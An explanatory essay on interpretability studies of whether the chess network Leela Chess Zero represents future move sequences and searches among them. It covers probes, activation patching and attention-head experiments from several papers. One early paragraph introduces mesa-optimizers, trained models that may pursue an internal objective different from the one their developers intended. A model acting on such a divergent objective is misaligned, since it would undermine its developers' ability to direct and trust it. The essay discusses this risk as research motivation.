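# What a single represented future line shows about learned search

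## Principal lines, look-ahead and search: the terms and a worked example

Chess programs have long chosen moves by search, which means generating possible continuations, scoring the positions they lead to, and playing the move with the best prospects. Some newer programs pair search with a neural network that learns from very many games to suggest good moves and judge positions. The network plays well even without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied one such network, from the engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela), and found that in some difficult positions it represents the best future line of play and uses it to choose the next move.

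It is less clear how the network arrives at such a line. It might have examined several lines and kept the best one, or it might have reached the same line with far less computation. Jenner and colleagues looked at a single line and did not test whether the network compares it with others. They reserve the word "search" for that comparison. Look-ahead means using a representation of future moves to choose the present one, whether or not the network considers alternatives. Search means examining several candidate moves or plans and choosing among them by their scores.

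The difference matters for AI safety because a trained model that searches may have a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warned of this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They defined a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that itself searches for options that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it.

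### How a chess engine searches

Below, a "move" is one action by one player, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the first player's second action. Chess players often count White's action and Black's answer as a single move. To avoid confusion, programmers call one action a ply, a term that *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) traces to a 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel.

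The positions that can arise from the present one form a tree. The present position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each new position has branches of its own. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described how a machine could use this tree, and most early chess programs built on his account.

The program first expands the tree by listing the legal moves, making each one on an internal board, listing the opponent's replies to it, and so on. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give around a thousand possibilities, and a whole game gives something like 10^120. Because the program cannot search to the end of the game, it stops at a chosen depth and evaluates the positions there. Shannon's sample formula mostly counts material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight,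 1 for a pawn), with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of moves available.

Then the program passes the values back towards the root. When the opponent is to move, a position takes the lowest value among its branches, since the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. When the program is to move, the position takes the highest value. Shannon's illustration has three first moves with three replies to each, which makes nine end positions. The worst reply to the first move leaves a value of +1, and the worst replies to the other two leave -7 and -6, so the program plays the first move. A much higher value elsewhere among the nine would not change this choice, because the opponent could avoid it.

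A search program needs to keep very little of the tree in memory at once. The program Shannon outlined takes the replies one at a time, compares each new value with the one it has kept, and discards the worse; then it does the same with the first moves. He estimated that some 3,000 bits of storage would be enough to play three moves deep, although a search of three moves by each side involves about a billion evaluations. Marsland describes the usual search order as depth-first, meaning the program follows one branch down to the depth limit before it backs up and tries the next. Practical engines also use alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that provably cannot affect the final choice.

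A principal line, or principal variation, is the sequence of best moves for both sides from a given position. An engine needs little extra computation to find one. Whenever the search passes a value up a level, it can also pass up the move that produced it, so when the best value reaches the root, the program has the whole sequence of moves behind that value. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Triangular PV-Table* describes an array that engines use to keep track of these moves. The engine reports only its own estimate of the principal line, and a deeper search may overturn it.

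In Shannon's small tree, the principal line consists of the move worth +1 and the opponent's best answer to it. The program also evaluated the other eight end positions, but the principal line doesn't include them. So a thorough search can end with a single line in memory, and someone who inspected only that result could not tell how many other lines the program had examined.

### The network inside the engine

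*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that replaces the handwritten evaluation formula with a neural network. For each position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value estimate, which is a prediction of how the game will end, from -1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). The part of the system that produces the move probabilities is called the policy network.

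AlphaZero still searches, but selectively. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulated games from the present position. Each simulation favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The program then chooses its move according to how many times the simulations visited each first move. Guided by the network, AlphaZero searched only 80,000 positions a second in chess, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine it played.

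Leela follows the same design. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that its policy output learns to match the visit counts from such searches, while its value output learns to match the final results of the games. The network therefore learns to give immediately the answer that a search took many simulations to find. It may have learned to do some searching of its own, but it could also match a search's answers without carrying one out.

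To study this, researchers remove the external search and examine a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from a board position to a set of move probabilities. Jenner and colleagues report that even without the search, Leela reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

In a forward pass, the network's layers run in order, and each computes new numbers, called activations, from those the previous layer produced. The version of Leela in these studies has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which gives researchers an obvious place to look for a future move. Any search inside one forward pass has to fit into those 15 successive layers, although each layer can do many computations in parallel.

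Sandmann and colleagues sent the activations from an intermediate layer directly to the policy output, which shows what the network would play if it stopped at that layer. In one puzzle the favoured move changed from a queen move to a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the knight sacrifice that solves the position. So even within a single pass, a "first guess" can mean the move favoured in earlier layers, which later layers may keep or replace.

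Some networks get more computation steps by running the same layers repeatedly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The network has three layers and runs them three times per game step. Each run, called a tick, starts from the internal state left by the previous one. Such a network can form part of a plan in one tick and change it in the next, and researchers can inspect the activations in between.

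### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers mainly use two tools to find a future line in a network. One is a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a chosen fact from the activations of an already trained network. In chess, the fact might be the square on which the third move will land. If the probe is right in positions it has not seen before, the activations contain that information in some form.

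A probe may compute the answer itself. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their probes tiny (the smallest had 160 parameters) and by training comparison probes on the bare board, which did much worse. Other researchers use a copy of the network with random weights as the comparison. But even a sound probe shows only that information is present. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from causal use, which researchers can establish only by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes with them.

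Activation patching is an intervention of this kind. It replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input, to test whether the output depends on that part. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence and overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the overwritten part carried information about which landmark the sentence named.

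In chess, the two inputs are a position and a near copy of it, perhaps with one piece added or removed, that has a different best move. Researchers run the network on the original position but replace one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered position. A sharp fall in the probability of the original best move indicates that the network's output depended on the replaced activations. The opposite experiment puts original activations into a run on the altered position and tests whether they are enough to restore the original best move.

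Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If either of two components can do a job alone, spoiling one of them changes nothing, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it is unimportant. Patching also tests only the information that differs between the two inputs. Information the inputs share stays in place during the swap, so the experiment cannot show whether the network uses it.

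### Two positions

The possible methods can give different results in a small invented example. The player to move has three possible first moves, a, b and c, and the network's first guess gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Move b is the safe default, a quiet move that keeps the game roughly level. Each first move begins a line of three moves. Move a is followed by the opponent's reply a2 and then the third move a3, and the lines from b and c follow the same pattern. For simplicity, the most likely continuation after each first move is also the best one for both sides, so the methods can differ only in how they treat the first moves.

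| First move | First-guess probability | Value at the end of the line, Position One | Value at the end of the line, Position Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | +0.9 | -0.4 |
| b (safe default) | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| c | 0.1 | -0.4 | +0.9 |

The values are on AlphaZero's scale, from the point of view of the player to move. In Position One, the first guess is right. Position Two has the same first guess, but the outcomes of a and c are swapped, as can happen in chess when one piece is on a slightly different square.

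There are four readings of a network that represents a single future line:

- In multi-move pattern recognition, the network has learned to associate a type of position with a move, including conditions on squares that matter later in the line, and it does not work through the moves.
- In a greedy rollout, the network extends its first-choice move step by step with the likeliest continuation and never compares it with other first moves.
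- In verification of one proposal, the network works out where one proposed move leads, then either plays it or falls back on a default that it does not examine.
- In sequential tree search, the network examines branches one after another, holding one at a time and remembering the best result so far.

All four play a in Position One. The greedy rollout begins with a because 0.6 is the highest probability, extends it to a2 and a3, and plays it. Verification follows the same three moves, finds +0.9 at the end and accepts the proposal. Sequential tree search also begins with a and stores +0.9. It then tries b, which yields +0.1, and c, which yields -0.4, and returns to a because neither result is higher. A pattern recogniser that has learned this type of position plays a directly. Its activations also carry information about a2 and a3, because its conditions concern the squares of those later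 moves.

In every case, a researcher who inspected the network at the end of its computation would find the line a, a2, a3, and patching the square where a3 lands could lower the probability of a. The tree search held two other lines for a while, but they had lost by then and the final choice no longer depended on them. Collecting a thousand more positions like this one would not help tell the cases apart.

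The methods differ in Position Two. The greedy rollout still plays a, and the line it represents ends at -0.4. Verification follows the same line, rejects it and plays b. Any acceptance threshold between -0.4 and +0.9 gives this result and also accepts a in Position One. Sequential tree search stores -0.4 for a, replaces it with +0.1 for b and then with +0.9 for c, and plays c. The pattern recogniser's move depends on its training. It plays a if it has not learned to tell the two positions apart, and c if it has learned the detail that makes c work.

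## The evidence for a single future line in the chess network Leela

Jenner and colleagues looked for one future move, the third, which the player makes after the opponent replies. They chose positions in which they already knew what that move should be and tested whether Leela's activations contain it. They then altered the activations to test whether Leela's choice of the first move depends on the third.

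### The network and the puzzles

The version of Leela in this study has 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about as many as the smallest GPT-2 language model. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but it works on squares instead of words. The squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in each of the network's 15 layers. Each head gives a weight to every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 weights), and each weight controls how much information passes from one square to another.

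The network scores each possible move from the final activations on just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (its target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers store information about future moves in a similar way, so that information about a rook's later move to h4, for example, would be on h4. They used this guess to decide where to look. It was right mainly for target squares, and they could not say for certain why the squares that pieces leave matter so much less.

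They also trained the network a little further, until it played equally well from the current position alone. Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game, so an experimenter who moved one piece would otherwise have to invent a history to match.

The positions came from the Lichess puzzle collection, in which each puzzle has a single winning first move and comes with its principal line. In the paper's main example, White checks the king on h8 by moving a knight to g6. Black can only capture it there with a pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

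Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles, many of them easy enough to solve by recognising a familiar pattern. To remove the easy ones, they used a far smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, and dropped any puzzle in which it gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line. They also dropped puzzles in which the large network gave any of those moves less than 50%, because when Leela fails a puzzle it may well represent a wrong continuation, and the researchers would not have known which of the many to look for. Finally, they required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because a fairly obvious reply leaves only one candidate for the third move.

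About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed. The researchers picked the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on the experimental results. In a blog post announcing the work, first author Erik Jenner recalled that ordinary tactics puzzles had given noisy results and often small effects, and that removing the ones the small network could solve made the results cleaner at once. The published averages therefore describe a narrow class of sharp, forcing positions. Jenner had the impression that the same mechanisms are much less common in random positions.

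### Patching the third move's square

For activation patching, each puzzle needs a near copy with a different best move. A program generated candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square, which usually gave a few hundred. It kept a candidate only if the change cut Leela's probability for the original best move below 10% and hardly affected the small network's probability for that move. It also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often made some other move extremely good, for example by leaving the opponent's queen open to capture. From the rest, it chose the candidate that changed the small network's move probabilities least. This was meant to isolate whatever allows Leela to solve puzzles that the small network cannot.

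In the example, the altered copy has a piece on h6, between h4 and h8, so the rook no longer gives mate and the knight sacrifice fails.

The researchers then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the damage in log odds. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0.

In the early layers, the altered square necessarily matters most because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the first move's target square matters most because the output takes the move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, the third move's target square also becomes important, which the network's design did not guarantee. Overwriting that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. This would reduce a 50% probability to about 13%, because the odds would fall from 1 to e^−1.88,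 or roughly 0.15.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle and averaged their effects. The average was 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%. This is a demanding control because the line fixes the third move's square before the experiment starts, while the competing square is whichever one does the most harm in that puzzle.

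In the example, the activations on h4 are replaced with those from a board that has a piece on h6. If this makes the network less likely to choose the knight move, then by layer 10 the activations on h4 must reflect how a piece on h6 would affect the plan. That result would be consistent with a network that has worked out the line, but a network that only recognises this type of mate would also need information about h4.

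### Cutting the links between squares

If information about the third move is stored on that move's target square, some component has to carry it to the first move's target square, where it can affect the output. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads, one at a time. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other head.

The attention head L12H12 often gives a high weight to the link that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In 29.8% of puzzles, this was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. To test this, they set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%.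 Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less harm. A forward pass involves about 1.5 million attention weights, so an effect of this size from a single one is striking. The head's place in layer 12 also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters up to about layer 11 and the first move's square dominates after layer 12.

The effect also varies between puzzles. In most of them, cutting the link lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. Jenner and colleagues expected other heads to carry information back too.

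The researchers also looked for heads that might compute what the third move would achieve. Many heads in Leela have weights that follow the moves of one type of piece. A rook head, for instance, mostly links squares that a rook could travel between. The researchers inspected the weights by hand and identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread through all the layers. If the network computes what a rook on h4 would attack, it might use the rook heads.

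For this test, the researchers used only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, so that the move had further consequences. In the attention heads that match the piece making the third move, they set to zero every attention weight that carries information out of the move's target square, except the one leading to the square the piece came from. Keeping that weight leaves the move available to the network and removes only what follows from it. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The same change had little effect in heads for other pieces or around a randomly chosen square.

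These cuts hurt the network's play on far more puzzles than the L12H12 cut, but they also removed many more weights, across dozens of heads that probably serve simpler functions as well. The controls make general damage an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the network plays the line forward on an internal board.

All the main results also hold for the network's value estimate, which is its predicted chance of winning. When Jenner and colleagues measured this instead of the probability of the correct move, the third move's square and L12H12 again mattered, and another head, L14H3, mattered even more than L12H12. Interfering with the future move therefore changes the network's rating of the position as well as its choice of move. This is not independent confirmation, however, because the two outputs share nearly all of the network.

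### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show that certain squares and links matter, but not what information they hold. To find out, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to name the square where the third move lands. The probe starts from the first move's target square, which the network's own output supplies, and gives every square y on the board a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c

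Here h_1 stands for the activations on the first move's target square and h_y for those on square y. The learned matrices U and V reduce the 768 numbers on each square to 32. The dot multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry and adds the products, and c is a learned constant. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. An attention head compares two squares in much the same way, and the researchers modelled the probe on the head L12H12. They trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

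The probe's accuracy mostly rose through the layers and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of Leela with random weights, reached 15%. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even an untrained network preserves some information about the board that a probe can use. Training accounts for the gap between 15% and 92%. The high accuracy is partly due to the choice of puzzles, which each have one obvious reply and one winning continuation. A position with several good replies would have no single third move to predict.

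In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan asked Jenner how solid the probing result is. Jenner replied that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. The interventions are stronger causal evidence, but it takes an argument to show that they relate to future moves at all, whereas the probe clearly concerns a future move.

An experiment that combined the two would give stronger evidence. One could use the probe to find the direction in the activations that represents a particular third move, then remove it or replace it with another. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction often hurts the network's play, but that other arbitrary changes to the activations hurt it just as much. The team also had no result in which adding a direction made the network play towards a different future move. So the probe can decode the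 third move from the activations, but nobody has shown that the network's choice of move depends on the pattern the probe uses.

### The opponent's reply and the shared square

Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect at the square of the opponent's reply, even though the third move makes sense only after a particular reply. They offered two possible reasons. The first is that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, partly because the puzzles were selected that way. The second is that damaging the network's information about the opponent's best reply may not steer it away from the first move, since White's move looks at least as good when Black's best defence is missing from the calculation.

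The choice of puzzles also makes the activations harder to interpret. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. The share is higher because opponents usually capture a sacrificed piece at once, and the small network is probably worse at finding sacrifices. When both moves land on the same square, activations there could concern the first move, the reply, or both.

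Jenner and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on the puzzles where the two squares differ. The reply's square still had little effect, so the overlap had not been hiding a larger one. Most of the other effects kept their general pattern but were much weaker. The exception was head L12H12, where cutting the link from the third move's square to the first move's square now did less harm than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights, so the head may work differently in these positions.

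*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), a follow-up study of the same network, supports this. It sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. L12H12 had a strong effect when the first two moves land on one square and the third lands elsewhere, but no single head had a strong effect when all three squares differ. The link in L12H12 also mattered more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in longer lines without a mate. L12H12 is best seen as part of the mechanism for one common type of tactic, a sacrifice followed by an attack elsewhere.

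Cruz also extended the experiments to longer lines. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most of the longer puzzles, and probes recovered a little information about the seventh. An opponent's reply that lands on a square of its own had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles, although probes could read it from the activations. Patching one square at a time can miss information spread over several squares, so this does not prove that the network does not use the reply. Still, the causal evidence is for the player's own later moves, while the evidence for the complete line, including the opponent's replies, comes mainly from probes.

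### Positions where the network plays something else

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the line they looked for begins with the move the network plays. Sandmann and colleagues dropped that condition and collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favours the correct move but the final output does not. To make sure the network could follow the winning idea, they required it to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves had been played.

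The same experiments gave similar results on puzzles that Leela failed to solve. The third move's square had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one puzzle, cutting the single link in L12H12 lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The effects were somewhat smaller overall, as expected when the correct move's probability is already low.

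So the network can represent a future line that raises the probability of its first move, yet still play a different move. A researcher who finds a line this way has found one influence on the network's choice, and in solved puzzles that influence happens to favor the move the network plays.

### What the authors claimed

Jenner and colleagues called their findings an existence proof of learned look-ahead in the preprint and clear evidence of it in the published version. In both, they apply the claim only to some positions. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compares lines, do not describe its algorithm, and studied only unusually complex positions. They also note that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do.

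The effects also vary within the filtered puzzles. Jenner told Filan that they tend to be large where they appear, but that some puzzles show none. The team examined some of the puzzles without effects by hand and thought they could explain them, though Jenner acknowledged that this might not convince readers. He guessed that some look-ahead is always running, because it is hard for a network to switch a mechanism off completely, and that in many positions simpler rules determine the move without it.

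Jenner went further than the paper in the blog post, strongly suspecting that Leela sometimes compares several lines. But Jenner also described how a network could look ahead without search, by examining one promising line and otherwise playing a safe move. Later work has looked for second lines directly. Cruz tested puzzles with two good continuations, and Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced parallel pathways for different candidate moves in a newer Leela network.

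### How the line arose

In the puzzles where the interventions have an effect, information stored at the third move's square influences the network's choice of first move. The control squares, control heads and random network make it hard to attribute the results to general damage from the interventions or to computation by the probe itself. But the experiments do not show how the network obtains that information.

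Jenner described to Filan two ways the network might choose a move. It might start from a desirable future move, such as a checkmate, and find the first move that prepares it. Or it might start from several possible first moves, find a good continuation for each, and use the continuations to judge them. In the knight puzzle, the first method would start with the rook on h4 and work back to the sacrifice that opens the file. The second would try the sacrifice among other moves and keep it because it leads to mate. The experiments don't distinguish between these methods, since both connect h4 to the choice of g6.

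These experiments would also probably miss any lines that the network examined and rejected. Jenner and colleagues trained their probe only on the correct third move, and they scored each intervention by how much it lowered the odds the network gave to the correct first move. Disrupting the representation of a losing alternative may well leave those odds unchanged, for the same reason that disrupting the representation of the opponent's reply might.

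Keeping only solved puzzles adds to the problem. In Position Two of the worked example, a greedy rollout and verification of one proposal both miss the best move, c. A network that used either method would fail the puzzle, and the researchers would discard that puzzle. A network that used tree search, or a pattern recogniser that had learned the decisive detail, would solve it and have information about c3 in its activations. In either case, overwriting the square of c3 could lower the probability of c. The researchers would still keep every puzzle in which the greedy or verifying network's first guess was right, and in those puzzles the experiments would also find one future line that affects the move.

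## Whether finding one line means that only one is present

The claim that Leela represents one future line could mean that researchers looked for one line, that they found the line they looked for, or that the network represents no other. The experiments so far support the first two meanings for the puzzles they cover. The explanations that the network does a greedy rollout or verifies one proposal depend on the third, because in both the network works out a single line.

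### What a probe for the correct move can find

Suppose a network computes all three lines of Position One in parallel, so that its activations carry a3, b3 and c3 up to the last layer. Jenner and colleagues' probe converts its scores for the 64 squares into probabilities that add up to 1, and the only right answer during training is the square of a3. Training penalizes any probability placed on b3 or c3, which pushes the probe to ignore them. A well-trained probe would therefore pick a3, just as it would if the network had computed only a3. Its accuracy measures how well the correct third move can be read from the activations, but not whether other lines are present.

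The choice of puzzles also makes it harder to tell whether Leela represents a second line. Keeping only puzzles with a single clear continuation was a sensible way to test whether Leela looks ahead at all, but it removed many of the positions where a second line would matter most. It also left no known second line to train a probe on.

Even in suitable positions, it is unclear what a probe should detect. In the blog post, Jenner asked how a network might store several plausible futures. It might represent only the most likely future position, the probability of each plausible one, or the positions that would follow from particular moves. A probe designed for one format could fail on a network that uses another, so failing to find a second line would be weak evidence that there is none.

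Patching can miss a rival line for a different reason. Damage to a rival line would be more likely to raise the odds of the correct move than to lower them, but Jenner and colleagues reported the largest decrease for squares outside the main line.

The forgotten puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues show why this matters. In 68.3% of them, the network plays a quiet move instead of the correct one. The main experiments again followed only the correct line, so they don't establish whether the move the network played had a line of its own. It may not have needed one, since Sandmann and colleagues attribute the final choice to a general preference for safe play in the late layers.

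### Positions with two good first moves

Filan suggested that Jenner test this more directly by taking a puzzle with two routes to checkmate, blocking the one the network prefers, and seeing whether it switches to the other. Jenner's team had briefly tried something similar on a few puzzles they set up themselves. When they intervened on only one of the two first moves, the network's evaluation stayed high. Intervening on both had a larger effect than the two separate effects combined, and the network no longer rated the position as winning. Jenner compared this to a logical "or" or a maximum, and a search program also takes the maximum when it is the player's turn to choose. The team did not publish the result, because they had no easy way to find many such puzzles automatically.

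The network could produce the same pattern by simply adding the two routes' contributions, if the team measured the evaluation as a probability of winning. Suppose the log odds of winning are −3 with neither route, and each route adds 6. The log odds are then 3 with one route and 9 with both, so the probability of winning is 5% with neither, 95% with one and 99.99% with both. Blocking one route lowers the probability by only about 5 percentage points, while blocking both lowers it by about 95.

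Cruz ran a larger test on 609 puzzles, chosen from about 4 million on Lichess because they met several conditions. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either one, it had to give at least 70% to a particular reply and then at least 70% to a particular third move. This produces two three-move lines, A and B, one of which is the puzzle's principal line. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, so that Cruz could tell their effects apart. The principal line could not end in checkmate, because Leela seems to process mates differently. The altered board that supplied the replacement activations had to make both first moves worse, so that it did not favour either line from the start.

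Patching the square where B's first move lands consistently raised the odds of A's first move, which is unsurprising because the network computes B's score partly from that square. But patching the square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move too, and the same happened with the lines reversed. Information tied to both lines therefore seems to influence the choice of move, which is hard to reconcile with a network that only represents one line.

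The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. Cruz attributes this largely to the probability being split between the two lines, and the arithmetic supports that. If A and B have 40% each and all other moves share 20%, eliminating B completely raises A only to 67%, a gain of 1.1 in log odds. The samples were also small. Cruz plotted four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and in half to two thirds of the puzzles the probabilities of the two first moves still differed noticeably.

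The plotted results are averages, so Leela might still represent only one line in each puzzle. If it represented only line A in half of the puzzles and only line B in the other half, both third-move squares would still matter on average. Showing that one forward pass contains both lines would require counting the puzzles in which both squares matter.

A few positions that Cruz made by hand come closer to this. Each has two first moves that lead to mate, a situation Cruz could not find in the Lichess collection. The attention head L12H12 linked the third move's square to the first move's square in both lines during the same pass. It also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other, whereas in the 609 puzzles it seemed to handle the lines independently. The links were weak in a position where Leela chose neither mate, and became much stronger after Cruz changed the position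 so that Leela preferred the mating moves.

A rise in A's odds does not show that the network has compared the two lines. Leela gives every legal move m a score z(m) and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(m) = e^z(m) / (sum of e^z(k) over all legal moves k)

The log odds of A's first move are therefore its own score minus the logarithm of a sum over all the other moves:

log odds(A) = z(A) − ln(sum of e^z(k) over all legal moves k except A)

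A lower score for B shrinks that sum and raises the odds of A, even if nothing about A has changed. If A and B are the only serious candidates and start with equal scores, lowering B's score by 1 raises A's probability from 50% to 73%. So Cruz's result may show only that B's future supports B. If patching B's third move also changed A's own score, the lines would have to interact inside the network, but Cruz measured log odds, which don't distinguish a change in A's score from a change in B's.

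A network could still search without any such interaction. It could work out where A and B lead, score each first move by the outcome, and favour the higher score in its last step. It would then be choosing between plans by their scores. The four readings don't include this kind of parallel search because they start from a single line. The experiments don't show that the scores come from working out the lines, since a pattern recogniser with a learned condition on each third-move square could respond to patching in the same way. Cruz acknowledges that they cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

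### Separate pathways in a newer network

Lin and colleagues started from the candidate moves rather than from a future line chosen in advance. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network, and trained simplified substitutes for its layers that break each layer's computation into thousands of features. Only 30 features of each type are active on a square in any layer, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". To find the features behind a move, the researchers switched off active features one at a time and recorded how the move's probability changed. They kept the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and measured the overlap by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either.

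| Positions | Average overlap | Roughly how many of each move's 100 features are shared |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (probabilities at least 0.8 apart) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused (probabilities at most 0.2 apart) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Lin and colleagues also tested how features affect one another by switching off earlier features and measuring the average relative change in later ones. In confident positions, the change was 67.1% for features behind the same move (cohesion) and 1.8% for features behind different moves (coupling). The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves.

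These figures are good evidence that BT4 computes the scores of its top two moves largely separately, but they do not show that either score depends on a future line. The output layer scores each legal move from the squares where the move starts and ends, so two moves with different squares will draw on different activations near the end of the network, whatever the earlier layers do. Lin and colleagues link the parallelism to this design. Their results fit this explanation, since the overlap nearly doubles when both moves start from the same square, and the influential features are concentrated on a move's two squares in the later layers.

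A greedy rollout could give the same result. In Position One, it needs first-guess probabilities of 0.6 for a and 0.3 for b before it extends anything, and mostly different features might produce the two probabilities. In that case, the network would have separate pathways for two moves but represent a future line for only one.

Noise in the choice of the second move's 100 features could explain part of the drop in overlap to 1.63% in confident positions. If the top two moves' probabilities are at least 80 percentage points apart, the second move can have at most 10%. Lin and colleagues mostly use moves above 25% when they examine individual pathways, because noise affects less likely moves more.

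Low coupling also does not show whether the network compares futures. A network would have low coupling if it evaluated two lines side by side and compared them only at the end, or if it scored each move by familiar patterns.

In one case study by Lin and colleagues, a single feature has a large effect on several moves. White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. When the researchers switched off a feature that marks White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. Its score, before conversion to a probability, rose from 2.04 to 3.53, while the pawn capture's score fell from 2.26 to −0.79. The feature therefore affects both moves directly, not only because probabilities must add up to 1. However, it describes a pawn that is already on the board.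 The same measurement on the third-move squares in Cruz's puzzles would be a better test of whether two future lines interact.

Another case study comes closer to showing several futures. BT4 gives a 42.7% probability to moving a knight to e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. Lin and colleagues interpret features in the pathway for this move as concerning a later queen move to f7, a bishop's development to g2 and a possible black queen reply on e7. If they are right, the network takes into account several continuations of the same first move. But this is only one position, and the conclusion depends on how people labelled the features.

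### How far the premise holds

That Leela represents only one line is more an assumption of the original experiments than a result. In positions with two good first moves, the evidence leans towards more than one line, mainly because the third-move squares of both lines affect the output on average and because L12H12 connects both lines in the handmade mates. Whether Leela computes both lines and plays the better one is still an open question.

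The same problem arises in any network where researchers find only one line. To argue that there is no other, they need a method that can detect a second line when one exists. They could train a probe on both third moves in positions like Cruz's, or test their method on the Sokoban network, which can represent competing routes. If the method found both lines there but only one in another network, that would be some evidence that the other network represents only one. They would also have to check every layer or tick, because a network may stop representing a rejected line before the end. Even if they never found two lines at once, the network might still have examined several in turn, as a sequential tree search does.

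## Recognising multi-move patterns without looking ahead

Multi-move pattern recognition is the explanation that assumes the least about the network. In this account, the network has learned from many similar positions which squares must be free or unguarded for a familiar tactic to succeed, and it never works out the moves.

p.b., a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, defended this explanation in the comments on the blog post in which Jenner and colleagues announced their results. p.b. used the paper's own example, where White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates with the rook on h4. Early in training, a network could learn that the knight move is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. Sometimes this rule fails. A black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, and a black knight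 on g2 guards h4. With more training, the network learns to give the knight move a low probability in those cases. It ends up with a detailed set of conditions, and some of them concern h4.

### Whether patching and probing could tell the difference

Any network that plays the knight sacrifice only when it works needs information about h4, however it obtains that information. p.b. concluded that patching and probing cannot, even in principle, distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition, because they detect the information but not its origin.

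p.b.'s explanation is convincing for the patching results, since the altered positions often change the kind of condition p.b. describes, but it is a little less convincing for the probe. Squares such as g8 and h6 also matter to the tactic, yet the probe usually identified the one where the third move lands. To account for this, a pattern recogniser would have to mark h4 as the rook's destination, not just as one of several squares that matter. It might well do so, because the same label would be useful in many related tactics, but this doesn't follow from p.b.'s argument.

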